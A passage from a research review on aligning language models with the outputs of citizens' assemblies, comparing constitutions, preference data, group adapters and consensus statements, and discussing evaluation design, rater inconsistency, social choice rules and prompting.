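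### What a sound test would need

The most direct test would compare two models, one trained on the answers a panel gave before deliberating and the other trained in exactly the same way on the answers the same people gave afterwards. Both models would then answer held-out questions from the same event. They would share any bias from the choice of panel, the data format or the training method, so a consistent difference between them should come from what changed during the event.

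For each held-out question *q*, let *d_q* be the change in the panel's average answer, minus any change in a control group that only took the surveys. Let *m_q* be the second model's answer minus the first's. The share of the change that carried over is then

$$s=\frac{\sum_q m_q\,d_q}{\sum_q d_q^2}$$

If the panel's answers to three questions changed by −1.0, +0.5 and 0, and the models differ by −0.4, +0.2 and +0.1, then *s* = 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4. A value near 0 would mean that the second model had learned nothing about deliberation that applied to new questions, even if it closely matched the panel's final averages. Unlike a correlation, *s* falls if the model moves in the right direction but not far enough.

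The test only works on questions where opinion moved. The American part of Meta's 2023 forum had only four of these, so holding out half would leave two. A developer would need an event with larger shifts, or several events combined. Holding out whole topics would be best, since the results for one survey question can reveal the results for neighbouring ones. The event should also be more recent than the base model's training data, because a model trained on the published results could appear to have predicted them.

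A model can't be expected to match a panel better than a second panel would. Two samples of the same public, deliberating separately on the same questions, would show how much the result depends on who attended. If that costs too much, the developer could compare half of the discussion groups in one event with the other half. The trained model should also beat both the original model with the panel's report in its prompt and a forecast that nobody changes their mind. Several training runs with different random seeds would show whether its lead is larger than the variation between runs.

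Averages alone would not show whether the model had lost the minority's views, so the developer should compare the full spread of answers and report separately on the members who were outvoted. Those members are also the best judges of whether a written answer states their reasons fairly, so they should rate answers from the trained and untrained models without knowing which is which. An AI judge could rate more answers, but only after the developer has checked its ratings against theirs.

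If a panel deliberated about how an AI should behave, testing the model's survey answers is not enough. Members of Meta's forum, for example, considered whether a chatbot may use past conversations without telling the user. A model trained on their conclusions could answer that survey question correctly and still bring up, in an ordinary conversation, something the user had said the week before. The test would have to include such conversations, and the panel would have to say in advance how the model should behave in them.

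## Statements, constitutions and preferences compared

A developer who wants to train a model on an assembly's conclusions can use consensus statements, an adapter for the group, a constitution or preference data. The best way to choose would be to train a model by each method on the output of the same deliberation, then give all four the same test. A limited search of the literature found no study that had done this.

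Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) come closest to comparing the routes directly in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They trained models on preferences and tested them against a constitution written by the public, but none of their models learned from the constitution. Huang and colleagues compared two constitutions with each other, and Zhao and colleagues compared two ways of training on the same survey answers. The table's figures therefore come from separate projects with different groups, models and tests, so they show the scale of each project but can't be used to rank the routes.

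| | Consensus statements | Group adapters | Constitutions | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Opinions, and ratings of draft statements | Answers to hundreds of survey questions | Proposed rules, and votes on them | Ratings of finished answers |
| Data and compute | 3,880 statements and 10,434 rated pairs, for a model with 70 billion parameters | 13,500 to 28,170 pairs per group, under three hours on one GPU | 75 clauses, from which a model produces thousands of training examples | 5,737 pairs from 145 people, used to update all the weights of models with up to 8 billion parameters |
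| Reach to held-out questions | The drafting skill carries over, but the group's view has to be in the prompt | Match with the group's favourite answer rose from about 40% to 47% | Varies greatly from one principle to another | Better fit to the public constitution, for uncertain reasons |
| Can the public read what was taught? | The statements, but not what makes a draft win | The survey answers, but not the adapter | Yes, but not how the model weighs the clauses | Only a long list of choices |
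| Revision | Collect new opinions, with no retraining | Retrain the adapter or detach it | Edit a clause, then retrain | Collect new ratings, then retrain |
| Minorities | Critiques raised their weight in the statement from 0.29 to 0.36 | Lost when training uses only the most common answer | Can block a clause but can't add one | Merged into a single score |

For an assembly of sixty people, a constitution would be the easiest route, because the assembly writes recommendations anyway. To supply preference data, the members would also have to rate answers. At the Hard Panel's rate of about 40 pairs per person, they would produce 2,400 pairs, less than half of that panel's total. An adapter like those of Zhao and colleagues needs the group's answers to at least 450 questions, far more than an assembly usually considers. The statement route needs less from each group, but only because the mediator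 has already been trained on data from hundreds of earlier groups. It produces a model that can write statements for the assembly, not one that has learned the assembly's views.

Constitutions are also easier for the public to scrutinize. Caputo argues that people can understand and debate a list of principles much more easily than the choices of crowdworkers, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes written principles as easier to audit and revise. But this helps the public only if the trained model follows its constitution.

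### Which principles a trained model follows

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested this separately for each of 185 principles. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model choose between pairs of answers according to each principle, and compared its choices with people's. Positively worded principles, such as "Choose the response that is most reliable", had 27% higher odds of matching the human choice than negatively worded ones.

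They then fine-tuned one model on Anthropic's 58 principles and another on 15 of them, chosen by a statistical method that removes overlap. Both models learned from 11,230 conversations. To test them, the researchers collected answers to 300 prompts from both fine-tuned models and the original model. A separate copy of Llama 3 then picked the better answer according to each principle.

The model trained on all 58 principles won 63% of comparisons judged on avoiding aggression and 62% of those judged on caution about medical advice, but only 26% on friendliness and 25% on putting humanity first. Its win rate averaged 45.5% across the 58 principles, so the model that had never been trained on them won more often overall.

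Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models follow specific prohibitions more easily than abstract goals. The wording can't be the whole explanation, because two of the ten best-followed principles are positive and the lowest-scoring one, on ethical sensitivity, is negative. The training conversations may matter more. They all came from a dataset about avoiding harmful answers, and a model that becomes more guarded will seem less aggressive but also less friendly. In addition, the judge was a small model, and another judge might have scored the answers differently.

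If the pattern holds, it is a problem for public constitutions. In Collective Constitutional AI, the public's clauses described good behaviour more often than Anthropic's did, and training may convey such clauses least well.

The model trained on only 15 principles averaged 45.9% when judged on all 58, about the same as the model trained on the full list. It was also better at resisting attempts to get around its safeguards (67.9% against 58.0%). A short constitution may therefore be enough for a developer. But members who spent a weekend arguing over a clause could find that leaving it out would have made no measurable difference.

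Small models can also break during this training. In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the Constitutional AI procedure on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, using DPO for the last stage. The model criticised and revised its own answers to about 10,000 provocative prompts and learned from the revisions. GPT-4o then picked the less harmful answer in each of about 5,000 pairs. Attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 71% of the time before the training and 42% afterwards.

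The average score on a test of two-turn conversations fell by 9.8%, from 6.05 to 5.46 out of 10. Most of the loss was in the second turn, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The first-turn score fell from 6.84 to 6.63. The model also began to end some answers by repeatedly wishing the user a great day. Zhang traced this to the revised answers in the training data, many of which contained strings of repeated emojis.

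Zhang concludes that self-improvement may require a larger model. One damaged model is weak evidence for that, particularly because the damage has a known cause that a developer could filter out. Kyrychenko and colleagues trained a model of the same size without the revision stage, and its scores in mathematics and general knowledge did not fall. A community with a small open model would benefit from reading a sample of the machine-written training data before using it.

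How well a model applies a constitution to cases its wording doesn't cover may depend on when the constitution is introduced in training. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers built a constitution into a model's training from the first token. The model followed the constitution better and chose more aligned actions in moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. Introducing the material midway through training did not improve its choices in the dilemmas. An assembly will almost always be adapting a finished model, so it should not assume that the model will extend its rules sensibly to new cases.

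### What a choice between two answers leaves out

Preference data avoids the problem of interpreting a rule because people judge answers directly, but it depends on those judgments being reliable. Ghafouri and colleagues, whose filtering of inconsistent raters reversed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm, looked for cases in which one person had rated nearly the same thing twice. In PRISM, the dataset behind the sortition study, the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 cases. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, with scores of 10, 50 and 100.

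In the second dataset, on harmful prompts, one rater scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and a reworded version of it at 0. Removing the less consistent half of the raters changed so many verdicts because the more consistent half judged prompts to be more harmful, by 13 points on average. Random inconsistencies would largely cancel out in a big enough sample.

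The reversals don't show that the consistent raters were right. Someone who scores nearly every prompt close to 100 will look very consistent, so filtering for consistency may partly select for severity. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce a better reward model. They reject inattention as the full explanation for the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too.

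Deliberation is supposed to give people more settled views. A developer could check whether it does by having panel members rate some of the same answers in two separate sessions, before and after they discuss the subject. Ghafouri and colleagues extend their warning to the principles behind constitutions, so votes on rules that people have read only once should get the same check.

Recording even a firm preference as a choice between two answers loses information. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But participants meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted the AI to present all sides, some wanted it to rely on experts or peer-reviewed work, and others wanted it to state facts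 even when they were unpopular. Two people could therefore choose the same answer as the more truthful one but disagree about the next pair.

On other subjects, participants disagreed. Among the 15% who mentioned whether an AI should seem human, 57% wanted it to and 33% did not. Many also attached conditions, such as never sounding human "unless otherwise asked". A single pair of answers can't express that rule. A developer could teach it with two sets of pairs, one where the user has asked for a human tone and one where the user hasn't, but would first need to know about the condition.

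Participants did not deliberate over these written answers either. They typically spent 13 minutes on the whole survey, and the question invited them to describe different behaviour for different contexts, which probably made conditional answers more common. The two people who sorted the answers into values agreed only moderately. The percentages are therefore rough, but the examples still show what a binary choice omits.

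### Recovering principles from preferences

Inverse Constitutional AI aims to recover the reasons behind people's choices from preference data. Henneking and Beger (2025) tested an improved version of the method in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*. On synthetic preferences generated from five known principles, the recovered principles predicted up to 94% of the choices in new pairs. On real human preferences about harmlessness, they predicted about 61%, while a constitution of irrelevant rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, predicted 57%.

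Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, identify a more basic difficulty: a list of principles does not specify how to combine them. If clarity and politeness favour answer A while accuracy favours answer B, the same list leads to A under a majority vote of the principles and to B if accuracy takes priority.

Across three datasets and six model set-ups, a language model that read the whole list of principles and then chose an answer agreed with a simple majority vote of the principles only 73% of the time. The language model matched the human choice in 64.5% of new pairs, and the majority vote did so in 60.7%. Some of the language model's lead may come from what it had already learned about good answers, in which case the constitution explains less of its success than it seems to.

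Rewriting vague principles using examples raised agreement between the two methods to 78% and nearly closed the gap in accuracy. It reduced disagreement between models much less. When two models both judged a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured about 73% of the time, while a single model's repeated judgments matched about 81% of the time.

The researchers argue that the same problem affects constitutions used for training. A developer who replaces the judging model with a newer one may change what the public's clauses mean without changing their wording. If the developer published the constitution with the name of the judging model and the rule for resolving conflicts, such a change would at least be visible.

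### Every route contains a voting rule

Training usually produces one model from many people's views, so there must be some way to decide whose view prevails. This is the subject of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, 2026) describes alignment as a chain from people's judgments to a learned objective to a trained model. The usual methods treat differences between raters as noise around a shared underlying view. If the raters hold different values, training on their combined judgments amounts to an election. Bachmann and colleagues point out that developers mostly hold such elections implicitly, or make the decision without consulting anyone.

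With preference data, the loss function acts as the voting rule. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) calls this arrangement a "hidden ballot box". According to *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026), the best-fitting reward model ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count, which gives an option a point each time a voter ranks it above another. The match depends on the data covering all pairs of answers evenly.

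Suppose that three members of a group rank three answers A-B-C and two rank them B-C-A. Across all pairs, A wins 6 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins 2, so the reward model puts B first. Without C, A would have beaten B by three votes to two, so including an answer that nobody ranks first changes the winner. The developer's choice of answers to be rated can therefore affect the outcome as much as the choice of raters.

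The other routes would treat the same five people differently. The Habermas Machine's election would choose A, which wins both head-to-head contests. An adapter trained on the group's most common favourite would also learn A. For a constitution, suppose each member approves of their top two options and the software puts the three and the two in separate opinion groups. The product formula would then select B, because nobody in the smaller group supports A.

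Two routes lead to A and two to B, although nobody has changed their mind. There is a good case for either, since A is the first choice of a majority and B is nobody's last choice. The members should choose between them, but in practice the choice is a side effect of the training method.

Social choice theorists evaluate voting rules by axioms, which are properties a rule must have whatever the votes are. For example, if everybody prefers one option to another, the rule must not rank the other higher. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model, along with a broad family of similar methods, fails basic axioms. It also constructs alternative rules with strong guarantees. The proofs concern reward models that score an answer by adding up its weighted features, which makes many rankings impossible.

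No set of guarantees can make the choice of rule neutral. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces modern social choice theory to Arrow's impossibility theorem from the 1950s, which proves that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions at once. An assembly can use guarantees to learn which faults its rule is certain to avoid, and its members can then decide which of the remaining faults they would rather live with.

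A guarantee also covers only one step. Sana and colleagues proved that the Soft Panel's training objective equals the Hard Panel's averaged over the lottery. But they say they did not try to solve the general problem of combining preferences, and they used the selected panel's ratings in an ordinary DPO loss. Even a perfect voting rule would not correct for ratings that people made up on the spot, or ensure that the trained model follows the result.

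### Putting the group's statement in the prompt

An alternative to all four routes is to put the group's statement in the model's prompt, without further training. In *Reflect*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how well this works. They wrote principles that models were unlikely to have learned already, such as a requirement to include a historical parallel from a non-Western context. GPT-4.1 then scored answers from 1 to 5 for how well they followed each principle. In a check with 50 people, its judgments of whether an answer violated a principle matched theirs at least 80% of the time.

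Scored against a constitution of 12 principles, GPT-4.1-mini averaged 1.68 without seeing them and 4.55 with them in its prompt. The researchers also had the model check its answers against the principles and revise any that scored poorly, which raised the average to 4.65 and cut violations from 7.7% to 3.5%. They then trained the model on 1,664 of the revised answers using supervised fine-tuning, after which it scored 4.60 without any constitution in its prompt.

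Training therefore worked, but it gained only 0.05 points over showing the model the principles in the prompt. It moved the instructions from the prompt into the weights. Bell and colleagues suspect that some of the learning was superficial, because the fine-tuned models may have learned to name the principles without always acting on them.

The DPO version scored 1.70, hardly better than no training. This doesn't show that DPO is unsuitable for constitutions, because the researchers ran it with a much lower learning rate than SFT, and the answers in each pair were probably too similar, since the model had seen the constitution before writing either one. If both answers follow a principle, the model can't learn to follow it from that pair. When Zhao and colleagues trained on survey opinions, DPO did better than SFT, so neither method is better for every kind of data.

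Prompting is less dependable on some models. With the same 12 principles in its prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged only 2.90 and violated a principle 47% of the time. Checking and revising raised the average to 4.16 and cut violations to 13%. Newer models may follow such lists better, but a developer would have to test the particular model.

A prompt can also convey what distinguishes one group from another. In *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers had GPT-4o predict the choices of two groups of annotators. Giving the model a constitution of principles recovered from each group's choices raised its agreement with the first group from 58% to 77%, but with the second only from 57% to 61%. When the researchers swapped the two constitutions, agreement fell to 50% for the first group and 38% for the second, so the model was responding to the content of the principles.

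Suh and colleagues give stronger evidence for training than the studies of group adapters do, since fine-tuning predicted the spread of survey answers much more accurately than their best prompt. In the adapter studies, Zhao and colleagues' one-line prompts barely brought their models closer to the groups, but those prompts only named the group, without describing its views.

The difference probably depends on whether anyone has written down the group's view. A pattern spread over thousands of survey answers is hard to put into a prompt, but a model can learn it through training. An assembly's recommendation is already written, and the invented one about stored conversations fits in a paragraph. The prompt could include its reason, its exception, the 16 votes against it and its review date, whereas every form of training data lost some of these. When the review came, the city could change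 the wording the same day.

The main drawback of putting the constitution in the prompt is that the model has to read it every time it answers. In Bell and colleagues' test, an answer with the constitution in the prompt used 742 tokens on average, and checking and revising the answer raised this to 3,717. A city could easily afford that for a chatbot with a few hundred users. For a service that answers millions of questions a day, it might be cheaper to train the model once on answers it had written with the constitution in the prompt. The prompted version would then be the standard for judging whether the training had lost anything.
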